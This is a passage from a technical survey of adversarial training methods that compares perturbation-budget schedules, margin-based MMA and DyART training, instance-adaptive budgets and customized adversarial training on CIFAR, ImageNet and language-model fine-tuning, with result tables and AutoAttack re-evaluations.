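| Full budget throughout | 60.2 | 31.9 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Zero, then full from epoch 5 | 64.2 | 29.5 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Zero, then full from epoch 12 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ramp over epochs 0–12 | 67.7 | 40.2 | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Ramp over epochs 0–30 | 78.4 | 44.7 | 63.3 | 21.8 |
| Ramp over epochs 0–50 | 82.3 | 40.3 | 75.4 | 19.9 |
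| Ramp over epochs 12–30 | 83.0 | 47.3 | 78.1 | 26.6 |
| Ramp over epochs 12–37 (main schedule) | 84.7 | 43.2 | 78.0 | 23.5 |
| Ramp over epochs 12–50 | 84.8 | 35.8 | 81.1 | 16.6 |

Switching suddenly from zero to the full budget at epoch 12 is worse than using the full budget throughout. Validation accuracy falls back to its initial level and never recovers. Lack of time alone does not explain the failure, because 38 epochs remain after the switch, more than the fixed-budget run needed to start learning. Shaeiri and colleagues' jumps from ordinary networks also failed. The gradual ramp avoids the problem, so starting from an ordinary network does not by itself prevent robustness.

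Ramps without the zero phase still do much better than a fixed budget if they are long enough. Starting the ramp at epoch 12 instead of epoch 0, and still reaching the full budget at epoch 30, adds 4.6 points of clean accuracy and 2.6 points of robust accuracy at 4/255. At 8/255, it adds 14.8 points of clean accuracy and 4.8 points of robust accuracy.

Much of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends on when the ramp ends. If the ramp starts at epoch 12, moving its end from epoch 30 to epoch 50 raises clean accuracy at 4/255 by 1.8 points and lowers robust accuracy by 11.5. Reaching the full budget at epoch 30 gives higher expected robustness than the main schedule, which reaches it at epoch 37 (67.1% against 66.4% at one budget and 55.1% against 53.6% at the other). These are test results for one backbone on one dataset, so they don't establish a better general setting, but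 they suggest leaving more than 13 epochs at the full budget.

The same team also tried drawing a random budget each epoch, uniformly between zero and the target. For Swin on Aircraft at 4/255, this gave 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy, better than the fixed budget but far below the schedule. In all 18 combinations of three backbones, three datasets and both target budgets, random draws gave higher expected robustness than the fixed budget and lower than the schedule. Both methods average about half the target budget over the 50 epochs, so the schedule's advantage probably comes from the order of the budgets. Random draws can expose the network to a strong attack before it has learned the task.

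An automatic version removes the need to choose the two epochs. It keeps the budget at zero until validation accuracy has changed by no more than 2% for five epochs, then raises the budget linearly until the end of training. On 12 combinations of backbone, dataset and budget, it avoided the failures of the fixed budget. Its robust accuracy was 2.2 to 7.4 points below that of the two-hinge schedule, and its expected robustness was 0.3 to 3.3 points lower. One likely reason is that it reaches the target budget only at the end of training, like the ramp over epochs 12–50.

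### Robust backbones gain less

If the schedule works by protecting an ordinary network from attacks it cannot yet handle, a robust backbone should need the schedule less. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this with four backbones that others had trained adversarially on ImageNet. The table gives clean and robust accuracy at 4/255 for some of these backbones and their ordinary counterparts.

| Backbone and dataset | Ordinary, schedule | Robust, fixed | Robust, schedule |
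| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin, Aircraft | 73.8 / 32.0 | 74.0 / 56.5 | 77.2 / 49.9 |
| ConvNeXt, Aircraft | 78.4 / 38.0 | 78.3 / 62.0 | 80.2 / 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt, Cars | 88.9 / 57.7 | 86.1 / 68.4 | 88.4 / 63.9 |
| ConvNeXt, Caltech | 89.4 / 61.5 | 85.2 / 67.1 | 87.9 / 66.9 |
| ViT, Caltech | 78.7 / 41.7 | 78.7 / 57.7 | 82.2 / 57.9 |

With a robust backbone, the schedule raises clean accuracy but usually lowers robust accuracy, by as much as 12.3 points for ConvNeXt on Aircraft. A fixed budget already works with these backbones, so the schedule isn't needed to prevent failed training. The epochs at zero budget probably undo some of the robustness from pretraining, and the network then has only 13 epochs at the full budget to regain it. The schedule acts like training with a smaller perturbation budget. On Caltech, however, clean accuracy rises by about three points with almost no change in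 robust accuracy.

The schedule lets ordinary backbones match or nearly match the clean accuracy of robust ones, but they remain much less robust. For Swin on Aircraft, the robustness gap is 24.5 points. A trainer who has a suitable robust backbone and cares most about attacks at the full budget should therefore use that backbone with a fixed budget.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which shares several authors with the work on schedules, complicates this advice. It compares 40 backbones, all fine-tuned at a fixed budget of 4/255. Ordinary backbones with supervised pretraining did best when the whole network trained for 50 epochs. Robust backbones did best when the whole network trained for only five epochs or when only the last layer was trained.

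Those rankings combine performance on unaltered images, under attacks in three norms, and under common corruptions such as blur, so they do not measure robustness at 4/255 alone. The study also included TRADES and tuned separate learning rates for the backbone and the new layer. Its results suggest that fixed-budget fine-tuning of ordinary backbones can work well in some settings, and that the failures on Aircraft and Cars may be partly due to choices other than the budget.

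### Keeping the full budget but limiting the damage

*LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trouble early in fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. An existing method trains the encoder to keep the embedding of an altered image close to the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered one. With fixed budgets, training was unstable at first and clean accuracy fell sharply, especially at 8/255 and 10/255. The encoder had no new task to learn, so the drop reflects damage to existing abilities rather than delayed task adaptation, but in both cases a strong attack disrupts an ordinary pretrained model.

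Their remedy leaves the budget alone and limits how far the embeddings of unaltered images may move:

$$\|\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\;\le\;\rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ_θ is the one in training. With ρ = 0.1, an embedding can move by at most about 32% of its original length. Training enforces this limit approximately, with a penalty whose weight depends on the image and grows where embeddings move too far. With this limit, clean accuracy stayed stable during training even at 10/255. A ramp is therefore not the only way to prevent early damage, though Khodabandeh and colleagues did not compare the two methods. Their limit would need changes for a task that requires embeddings very different from the original ones.

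### Shrinking the budget in language models

In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) reduce the budget, rather than raise it, when a perturbation fails to make an example harder. They study parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of parameters in a language model. LoRA, for instance, keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to each. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the method perturbs their embeddings, adding or subtracting ε in every coordinate according to the sign of the gradient.

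If the step is too long, the loss can rise and then fall again, as it can with single-step attacks on images. Suppose the change in loss is 3ε − 1000ε². At ε = 0.01 the loss falls by 0.07, so the perturbed example is easier than the original. At ε = 0.001 it rises by 0.002. Whenever the perturbed loss is below the clean loss, the program divides ε by ten and tries again, up to a set number of times.

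This corrects a failed attack, but it does not catch every budget that is too large. A perturbation that makes a sentence meaningless to the model also raises the loss, so the rule would accept it. The starting value therefore still matters a great deal. With 1,000 training examples from Banking77, a dataset of customer questions to a bank, LoRA reached 66.4% accuracy without perturbations. The results with perturbations were:

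| Starting ε | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on unaltered text | 67.4 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 4.4 |

Cohen and colleagues report that one iteration of the rule is enough if the starting value is suitable. They do not test the method without the rule, so how much the rule contributes to the results is unknown. They also acknowledge that the best ε varies between datasets.

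Training begins with three epochs on unaltered text and then switches straight to the chosen ε. A similar jump ruined Swin on Cars, but the perturbations here are tiny and mostly act as regularisation for small datasets, which may be why they raise clean accuracy. On Banking77, the gain for LoRA was 7.0 points with 5% of the training data and 0.2 points with all of it. In a low-data test with another language model, the method added 23.6 points of clean accuracy to LoRA but 1.3 points to full fine-tuning.

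The robustness tests use random edits, such as deleting or swapping words, rather than searching for the worst edit. In the low-data test, LoRA gained 17 to 19 points under such edits. Single-character typos often split a word into unfamiliar fragments and move its embedding far outside the budget. On another dataset, accuracy with deleted characters was 60.7% without the perturbations and 60.8% with them. A variant trained on actual character edits reached 65.1%.

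## Using each example's distance to the decision boundary as its budget

A ramp changes the budget over time, but all examples still share the same budget. Ding and colleagues' max-margin adversarial (MMA) training instead gives each correctly classified example a budget equal to its current margin. By the theorem described earlier, this is the budget at which training increases the margin itself. The budgets then grow with the margins, without a schedule.

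### The objective and its cap

MMA training minimises

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}J_\theta(x_j,y_j)$$

The first sum runs over the examples the model currently classifies correctly, where d_θ is the margin. The second runs over the misclassified examples, where J is an ordinary classification loss and β is the weight on this sum. The cap d_max is the only budget-like number the trainer chooses. An example with a margin above the cap adds nothing to the first sum, so training concentrates on examples with smaller margins.

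With the ten grey levels from the first section, a threshold of 100 and a cap of 8, only the points at 95, 98, 103 and 106 have margins between zero and the cap. Their margins fall short of the cap by 3, 6, 5 and 2, for a total of 16. The misclassified dark point at 105 enters the objective through J. If the threshold moves up to 101, the margins of the dark points at 95 and 98 each grow by 1, those of the light points at 103 and 106 each shrink by 1, and the total is still 16. The first sum therefore depends on the average of the capped margins and gives no priority to the smallest. Ding and colleagues contrast this with the classical support vector machine, which maximises the smallest margin.

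### The gradient of the margin

Increasing a margin by gradient descent requires its gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ. In fixed-budget training, the ball of allowed perturbations is the same for every θ, so the program can find the worst perturbation and lower the loss there. The margin is harder to differentiate because it is the length of the shortest perturbation δ that satisfies L(δ, θ) ≥ 0, where L is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. Changing θ changes which perturbations satisfy this condition, so Danskin's theorem, which requires a fixed constraint set, does not apply.

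Ding and colleagues get around the problem by following the shortest successful alteration, δ*, as the parameters change. It always lies on the decision boundary, so L(δ*, θ) stays at zero. If an update lowers the loss at the old δ*, the new one must lie further out, by the drop in loss divided by the slope of the loss in that direction. For the ℓ2 norm, this gives

$$\nabla_\theta d_\theta=-\frac{1}{\|\nabla_\delta L(\delta^*,\theta)\|_2}\,\nabla_\theta L(\delta^*,\theta)$$

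The gradient of the margin is therefore a negative multiple of the gradient of the loss at δ*. (The paper's own formula omits the minus sign, though the proof requires it.)

Suppose the loss is aδ − b with a = 2 and b = 20, so the margin is b/a = 10. At δ = 10, the derivative of the loss is 10 with respect to a and −1 with respect to b. Dividing these by the slope, a = 2, and reversing the signs gives −5 and 0.5, which are also the derivatives of b/a. One descent step on the loss at δ = 10, with a learning rate of 0.01, changes a to 1.9 and b to 20.01, which raises the margin to 10.53.

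In practice, the program finds δ*, adds it to the image, and takes an ordinary training step on the result, without having to differentiate the margin.

The formula assumes a smooth loss, a smooth norm and a single nearest boundary point. For common networks and the ℓ∞ norm, which are not smooth, Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result, that moving the parameters in some direction lowers the loss at δ* and thereby increases the margin.

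The algorithm also replaces L with a softer loss, because the highest wrong score can switch abruptly from one class to another and make the gradients unstable:

$$L_{\text{soft}}=\ln\sum_{j\ne y}e^{f_j(x)}-f_y(x)$$

Here f_j(x) is the model's score for class j. This loss is zero exactly when the model gives the correct class a probability of 50%. At that point the model may still classify the image correctly, for example if the most likely wrong class has a probability of only 20%. The soft boundary is therefore closer to the image than the real one, so the method increases a lower bound on the margin. The gradients of the soft loss and the usual cross-entropy loss have the same direction, so the method can use cross-entropy for the update.

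### One training step

The program stores a budget for every training image and processes each batch as follows:

1. It separates the images that the model misclassifies from those it classifies correctly.
2. It attacks each correctly classified image with PGD at the stored budget, using ten steps on CIFAR-10.
3. It keeps the direction of the resulting alteration and searches along it for the length at which the soft loss crosses zero. The search runs outward from the stored budget if PGD failed, and inward if PGD succeeded.
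4. It stores that length as the image's new budget. If the length is below d_max, the altered image joins the training batch.
5. It updates the parameters. Misclassified images count in unaltered form with weight 1. Correctly classified images count with weight 1/3 unaltered and 2/3 altered.

Suppose the cap is 32/255 and an image's stored budget is 6/255. PGD fails at that budget, so the program searches between 6 and 33.6, which is 1.05 times the cap. At the midpoint, 19.8, the loss is above zero, so the decision boundary lies between 6 and 19.8. Ten halvings locate it to within 0.03 of a pixel level. If the boundary is at 9, the program trains on the image altered by 9/255 and starts from that budget in the next epoch. Each halving needs only a forward pass, so the search takes less compute than the PGD attack before it.

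An image whose estimated margin exceeds the cap is used only in its unaltered form, with weight 1/3. Ding and colleagues added unaltered images to the original objective because, without them, the loss barely changed as they moved from an image towards its altered version. PGD follows the slope of the loss, so a flat loss weakens the attack used to find the boundary.

Comparing two kinds of test shows the effect. Ding and colleagues ran PGD on each network ten times, then added transfer attacks, which are altered images made to fool other networks. If transfer attacks succeed where PGD fails, the PGD results overstate the network's robustness. The table gives results in per cent for a cap of 32/255 and two random seeds.

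| Loss on unaltered copies | Seed | Clean | Direct PGD at 8/255 | With transfer attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 1 | 86.11 | 53.70 | 46.31 |
| No | 2 | 86.36 | 56.02 | 47.12 |
| Yes | 1 | 84.36 | 50.20 | 47.18 |
| Yes | 2 | 84.76 | 48.23 | 45.95 |

The extra loss narrows the gap between the two tests from 7–9 points to 2–3. It also lowers clean accuracy, which is odd for a loss on unaltered images. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to steeper losses producing stronger attacks during training, which shifts the emphasis towards robustness. At 8/255, however, robustness improved with one seed and worsened with the other, while at 16/255 it improved by two to three points with both.

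### Results on CIFAR-10

The next table compares MMA training to fixed-budget training on the same network design, WideResNet-28-4. It also includes a TRADES network that Ding and colleagues downloaded. The attacks used to measure robust accuracy include the transfer attacks.

| Method | Clean | Test 4/255 | Test 8/255 | Test 12/255 | Test 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 |
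| Fixed, 12/255 | 77.86 | 63.88 | 48.22 | 32.13 | 18.67 |
| Fixed, 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 24.07 | 11.45 |
| MMA, cap 20/255 | 86.56 | 66.92 | 46.89 | 29.83 | 16.55 |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 |

With a cap of 32/255, MMA training is about as robust at test budgets of 12/255 and 16/255 as training with a fixed budget of 12/255, and its clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher. Its lead over training with a fixed budget of 8/255 is larger at big test budgets than at a test budget of 8/255, where the lead is 0.7 points, less than the difference between MMA's two seeds.

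The method is also much less sensitive to its cap than fixed training is to its budget. Raising the cap from 12 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points, while raising a fixed budget from 8 to 16/255 lowers it by 16.3 points. Only 0.81% of images withstand an attack at 32/255, but the high cap does little harm because each image's budget depends on its margin. A trainer who doesn't know the attacker's budget could therefore set a high cap.

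TRADES is more robust than MMA training at every test budget up to 12/255, by 5.7 points at 8/255. MMA leads from 16/255 upwards, by less than two points. Expected robustness up to 16/255 is 52.1% for TRADES, 48.8% for MMA with either of the two larger caps, and 48.1% for the best of the three fixed budgets. The comparison favours TRADES somewhat, since it uses a larger network, WideResNet-34-10.

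On MNIST, giving each image its own budget did not improve on gradually raising one shared budget. Raising the shared budget to 0.45 gave 93.3% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.3 and 87.3% at 0.4, while MMA training, which sets individual budgets, gave 92.6% and 85.2% with a cap of 0.45. Ding and colleagues suspect that MNIST is easy enough for one schedule to suit every image.

### Which margins grow

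Ding and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 training images, which provides the main evidence that MMA training helps the most vulnerable examples. After training with the fixed budget of 2.5, 37.8% of these margins were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3. They conclude that fixed-budget training "gives up" on hard examples, while MMA training continues to increase their margins.

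A misclassified image has a margin of zero, and the network trained with a fixed budget of 2.5 misclassifies 34.8% of test images, compared with 17.9% for the MMA network. This 17-point difference is almost the same as the difference between the histograms, so much of the contrast may come from a fixed budget that was too large for good clean accuracy.

Training with a fixed budget of 1 gives a fairer comparison, because its clean accuracy is close to that of MMA training. Ding and colleagues also estimated margins for the first 1,000 test images with a different attack. The quartiles below include misclassified images, whose margins are zero.

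| Training, ℓ2 | Clean accuracy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Average margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, 1 | 83.8 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| Fixed, 2.5 | 65.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.19 |
| MMA, cap 2 | 84.2 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 | 1.03 |
| MMA, cap 3 | 81.2 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 | 1.09 |

Compared with training at a fixed budget of 1, MMA training leaves the median margin almost unchanged and slightly lowers the lower quartile. With a cap of 3, the gain is among margins that were already large. There is therefore no sign that the method favours hard examples over easy ones on new images. This is to be expected, because its objective is based on the average.

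### The released model under AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on about 50 published models, including the MMA network with a cap of 32/255. That network's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 41.44% under AutoAttack, compared with the reported 47.18%. The next table compares the MMA network with the fixed-budget network of Mądry and colleagues, which Ding and colleagues had also tested.

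| Attack at 8/255 | MMA, cap 32/255 | Fixed budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD and transfer attacks of Ding and colleagues | 47.18 | 44.68 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 50.12 | 44.75 |
| Auto-PGD, score-based loss, no target class | 50.26 | 46.03 |
| Auto-PGD, score-based loss, nine target classes | 41.74 | 44.28 |
| FAB, nine target classes | 42.47 | 44.75 |
| Square | 55.53 | 53.10 |
| AutoAttack | 41.44 | 44.04 |

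The MMA network is 2.5 points more accurate than the fixed-budget network under the original attacks but 2.6 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Nearly all of the change comes from targeting each incorrect class in turn, which lowers the MMA network's accuracy by 8.5 points and the fixed-budget network's by 1.8. On the MMA network, an untargeted attack seems to move too often toward one incorrect class when another is closer.

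Ding and colleagues had checked for such problems with SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradients. On 100 test images, it found no failures that PGD had missed. This check was not enough, perhaps because SPSA misses failures that the targeted attacks would find. Square, which also uses no gradients, finds far fewer failures than the targeted attacks do.

The fixed-budget network in the table is also the larger of the two. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) removed this difference in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* by training every method on WideResNet-28-10. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, fixed-budget training reached 53.20% and MMA training 44.02%. MMA training also had lower clean accuracy (83.22% against 85.65%) and lower robust accuracy at every test budget from 2/255 to 16/255. Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing method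 and may have tuned MMA training less carefully than its inventors would have. But their MMA result is higher than the released model's, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

AutoAttack lowered measured accuracy much less in the other settings. For an MMA network trained under the ℓ2 norm, accuracy at a budget of 0.5 fell only from 66.18% to 66.09%. On MNIST at 0.3, the MMA network's accuracy fell from 92.59% to 91.40%, still above the 88.50% of the fixed-budget network of Mądry and colleagues. The overestimate is therefore mostly a problem with ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the standard benchmark.

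### When the estimated margin is wrong

A weak attack probably does more harm in MMA training than in fixed-budget training, because the attack also sets the budget. Suppose an image of a cat is 5/255 from the region that the model labels "deer" and 14/255 from the region it labels "dog". If PGD moves the image towards "dog", bisection along that direction finds the boundary at 14/255. MMA training then stores 14/255 as the margin and pushes the "dog" boundary away, although the "deer" boundary is closer. With a cap of 12/255, the image would drop out of adversarial training. Fixed-budget training can also attack in the wrong direction, but it keeps attacking an image after an attack fails.

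The bisection cannot correct an error in the alteration's direction, since it changes only the length. The estimated distance to the soft boundary can therefore be too long but never too short. The soft loss causes the opposite error by placing the boundary too close to the image, but the two errors need not cancel for any particular image.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes one way an attack can go wrong like this. The loss L combines the highest score among the wrong classes with the score of the correct class. If the gradient of one term is much larger than that of the other, the attack mostly follows the larger one and can move away from the nearest failure. Targeted attacks help because they try several wrong classes instead of relying on one direction. The study's example is a toy model, so it is a guess that the same thing happens in MMA networks.

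A later measurement suggests that these networks are unusual. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimated the margins of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for 19 robust networks. They compared these with the images' logit margins, the highest class score minus the second highest. In 17 of the networks, the two measures ranked a random pair of images in the same order about 84% to 91% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. The figure was lowest for the MMA network, at about 64%, and second lowest, at about 72%, for a network that Xu and colleagues trained with their margin-based method.

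On an MMA network, then, a confident prediction is a poor indicator of how far away the boundary is. This is a problem for a defender who wants to flag vulnerable inputs without attacking each one. To catch 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255, a rule based on the logit margin would also flag 83% of the safe ones, compared with 13% to 33% for the 17 other networks. The MMA network's internal features still contain some information about the distance, since a small extra network trained on them ordered about 78% of pairs correctly. Ngnawé and colleagues do not explain why the two margin-based networks differ from the others.

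### Moving the boundary more exactly

Xu and colleagues designed Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which also increases margins directly. They first measured how one update of fixed-budget training at 8/255 changes the margins of the images in its batch. Margins shrank for about 29% of the correctly classified images whose margins were below 8/255, even though the update was computed from those images. The share was nearly the same whether the starting network was ordinary or already partly robust.

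DyART differs from MMA training in three main ways. It uses a formula for the margin's gradient that also holds for the ℓ∞ norm:

$$\nabla_\theta d_\theta=-\frac{1}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Both gradients on the right are taken at the nearest boundary point. The divisor is now the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels, because an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel at once. MMA training treats this divisor as a constant, although it differs between images. Where the loss is flat, the divisor is small, so the same drop in loss moves the boundary further.

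DyART also searches for the boundary differently, using 20 steps of a modified FAB attack. Each step approximates the boundary by a flat surface and moves to a point on that surface near the original image, so the search can change direction at every step, unlike a bisection. DyART's soft boundary is also closer to the real one. With ten classes, the correct class can lead by up to 2.2 in score at the soft boundary of MMA training, but by at most 0.44 at DyART's.

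The third change gives smaller margins more weight. Each image with a margin R below a cutoff r₀ adds e^(−αR)/α to the loss, so the weight on increasing its margin is e^(−αR). In the grey-level example, the dark point at 98 has the smallest margin, so this loss would move the threshold up, whereas moving it does not change the MMA training objective. But the effect is mild at the CIFAR-10 settings of α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255. If margins are on the same 0-to-1 scale as the cutoff, an image at the boundary has a weight of 1 and an image 16/255 away has a weight of 0.83.

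Margins exist only for images the model classifies correctly, so DyART starts with ten epochs of ordinary training. It then adds the margin loss to the ordinary loss on unaltered images. The table shows Xu and colleagues' results for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean | Test 2/255 | Test 4/255 | Test 8/255 | Test 12/255 | Test 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
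| Fixed budget | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 |

DyART matches the clean accuracy of fixed-budget training and improves robust accuracy by 1.5 points at 8/255 and 4.7 points at 16/255. Its expected robustness up to 8/255 is 71.1%, against 70.5% for the fixed budget and 64.1% for MMA training. Its lead of more than ten points over MMA training at 8/255 shows that margin-based methods aren't always weak under AutoAttack. Poor margin estimates may have limited MMA training, but DyART changed the weights and the loss as well as the search, so these results don't isolate the cause.

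In the single-update test on an ordinary network, the margin shrank for 15.3% of images less than 4/255 from the boundary with DyART, down from 29.2%. Some conflict between images remains, then, even when the training objective is the margin. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a smaller network, DyART reached 49.71% clean accuracy and 18.02% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 48.09% and 16.46% for a fixed budget.

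With 10 million synthetic training images, a DyART network reaches 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Another network of the same design, trained by a different method with 20 million synthetic images, reaches 92.44% and 67.31%. The DyART network's clean accuracy is 1.3 points higher and its robust accuracy 3.4 points lower, but because the training data also differed, we can't tell how much of this is due to the method.

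## Rules that search for a budget for each example

MMA training has to locate the decision boundary, and any error in that search becomes an error in the budget. Other methods use rougher rules, most of which adjust each training image's budget based on a simple signal, such as whether the last attack on it succeeded.

### Moving the budget one step at a time

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* starts from the argument that some images are too close to another class for the usual budget. Ideally, ε_i would be the largest budget whose ball contains no image of another class. That value is unknown, so Balaji and colleagues test what the current network can withstand. In each epoch, the program does the following for every training image:

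1. It attacks the image with PGD at the stored budget plus a step γ. If the network still gives the correct label, this larger budget becomes the candidate.
2. Otherwise, it attacks at the stored budget. If the network withstands that attack, the stored budget is the candidate.
3. If both attacks succeed, the candidate is the stored budget minus γ, which the program does not test.
4. It moves the stored budget a fraction β of the way towards the candidate, then attacks the image at the new budget and trains on the result.

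If the network misclassifies an image even without an attack, the program trains on the unaltered version.

For CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9/255 and β is 0.1, so a budget can change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch. The next table gives the values for one image over four epochs, with all budgets in units of 1/255.

| Epoch | Stored budget | Attack with the step added | Attack at the stored budget | Candidate | New budget |
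| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.00 | Fails at 9.90 | Not needed | 9.90 | 8.19 |
| 2 | 8.19 | Fails at 10.09 | Not needed | 10.09 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 8.38 | Succeeds at 10.28 | Fails | 8.38 | 8.38 |
| 4 | 8.38 | Succeeds at 10.28 | Succeeds | 6.48 | 8.19 |

In the fourth epoch, the network fails at 8.38 and then trains at 8.19, so the training attack probably succeeds too. Smoothing keeps one unlucky attack from changing the budget much, but it also makes the budget slow to follow a real change in the margin. If an image's margin stayed at 12/255, its budget would climb from 8/255 to 10.28/255 over 12 epochs and then stop. The rule therefore tends to leave the budget slightly below the margin, unlike MMA training.

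Training begins with a few epochs at a uniform 8/255, because a new network guesses at random and its errors would shrink every budget. On CIFAR-10, leaving out this phase raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 87.26% to 89.62% and lowered its robust accuracy from 41.16% to 38.08%. The phase lasts five epochs for this network, and the rule could lower a budget by at most 0.95/255 in that time. Early shrinking can't explain the whole difference, unless the runs without the phase also began from a smaller budget.

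### Does it beat the accuracy frontier?

The next table compares this method with fixed training at 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured at 8/255 with 1,000-step PGD.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed | Clean, adaptive | Robust, fixed | Robust, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20 | 87.26 | 42.36 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85 | 91.34 | 44.84 | 46.54 |
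| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11 | 63.90 | 19.91 | 17.11 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58 | 68.80 | 25.49 | 24.36 |

(For the larger network on CIFAR-10, two other tables in the paper give 90.67% clean accuracy instead of 91.34%.)

A smaller fixed budget also raises clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained networks at fixed budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, in steps of 1/255. Their method lies above the resulting trade-off curve, with or without the uniform phase. The size of the gain makes this plausible. In Hou and Liu's grid, reducing a fixed budget from 8/255 to 4/255 lowered robust accuracy under PGD by about 1.5 points for each point of clean accuracy gained. At that rate, ResNet-18 would have lost about six points of robust accuracy for its gain of 4.1 points in clean accuracy, but the adaptive network lost only 1.2.

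The average budget settled at about 11/255, so the method did not gain clean accuracy simply by using smaller budgets. But all the evidence comes from PGD, since AutoAttack did not exist in 2019. One warning sign is that the larger CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under direct PGD rose by 1.7 points, while its accuracy under attacks transferred from another copy of the network fell from 62.77% to 58.20%.

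On ImageNet, the comparison is with a fixed training budget of 16/255. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean | Test 4/255 | Test 8/255 | Test 12/255 | Test 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, 16/255 | 50.99 | 50.89 | 49.11 | 44.71 | 35.82 |
| Instance adaptive | 62.71 | 61.52 | 54.63 | 39.90 | 22.72 |

The attack targets a randomly chosen wrong class, which is usually much harder to reach than the nearest one. This probably explains why the fixed-budget network loses only 0.1 points at 4/255.

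On ImageNet, the adaptive network gains 11.7 points of clean accuracy over the fixed-budget network but loses 13.1 points at 16/255. Fixed training at a smaller budget could well produce a similar trade-off, but Balaji and colleagues trained no other fixed-budget networks on ImageNet. The evidence for beating the frontier therefore comes from CIFAR. At a test budget of 8/255, the adaptive ImageNet network is better both with and without an attack, but the natural comparison would be with a network trained at 8/255. Expected robustness, averaged over budgets from zero to 16/255, is 49.7% for the adaptive network and 47.0% for the fixed-budget network.

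### Raising the budget and softening the label

Customized adversarial training (*CAT*) removes the extra attacks. In the version described by Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), each image's budget ε_i starts at zero. In each epoch, the program attacks the image at ε_i + 0.005, an increase of about 1.3/255. If the attack fails, ε_i rises to the larger budget, up to a cap of 8/255; otherwise it stays the same. An image can reach the cap after seven failed attacks. The program also trains on the image from this attack, so the search adds almost no computation.

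The method also changes the label to match the budget:

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

Here y_i is the usual label, which gives the correct class a probability of 1, and u is a random probability distribution over the classes. With c = 10 and a budget of 8/255, the second term has a weight of 0.31, so the correct class receives a probability of 0.72 on average. With a budget of 0.005, it receives about 0.96.

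Cheng and colleagues pair individual budgets with soft labels because a successful search can bring the altered image to the decision boundary. With two classes, a good model should give each a probability of 50% there, but the usual label assigns 100% to one of them. They also argue that with individual budgets, this error differs from image to image and so distorts training unevenly. In an ablation on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network, neither change alone improved robust accuracy much, but the combination raised it substantially.

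The formula doesn't match this argument very well. An image far from the boundary reaches the cap and gets the softest label, even if its altered copy still clearly belongs to the original class. An image close to the boundary keeps a small budget and an almost unchanged label, although its altered copy lies where the two classes meet.

The 2022 conference version of *CAT* changes the rule so that a successful attack resets ε_i to zero. The program then computes the label from the new budget but still trains on the image that fooled the network. That image therefore gets the usual hard label, and only images from failed attacks get soft ones. The reset is meant to teach the network to resist attacks on the images where it failed.

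### Customized adversarial training under AutoAttack

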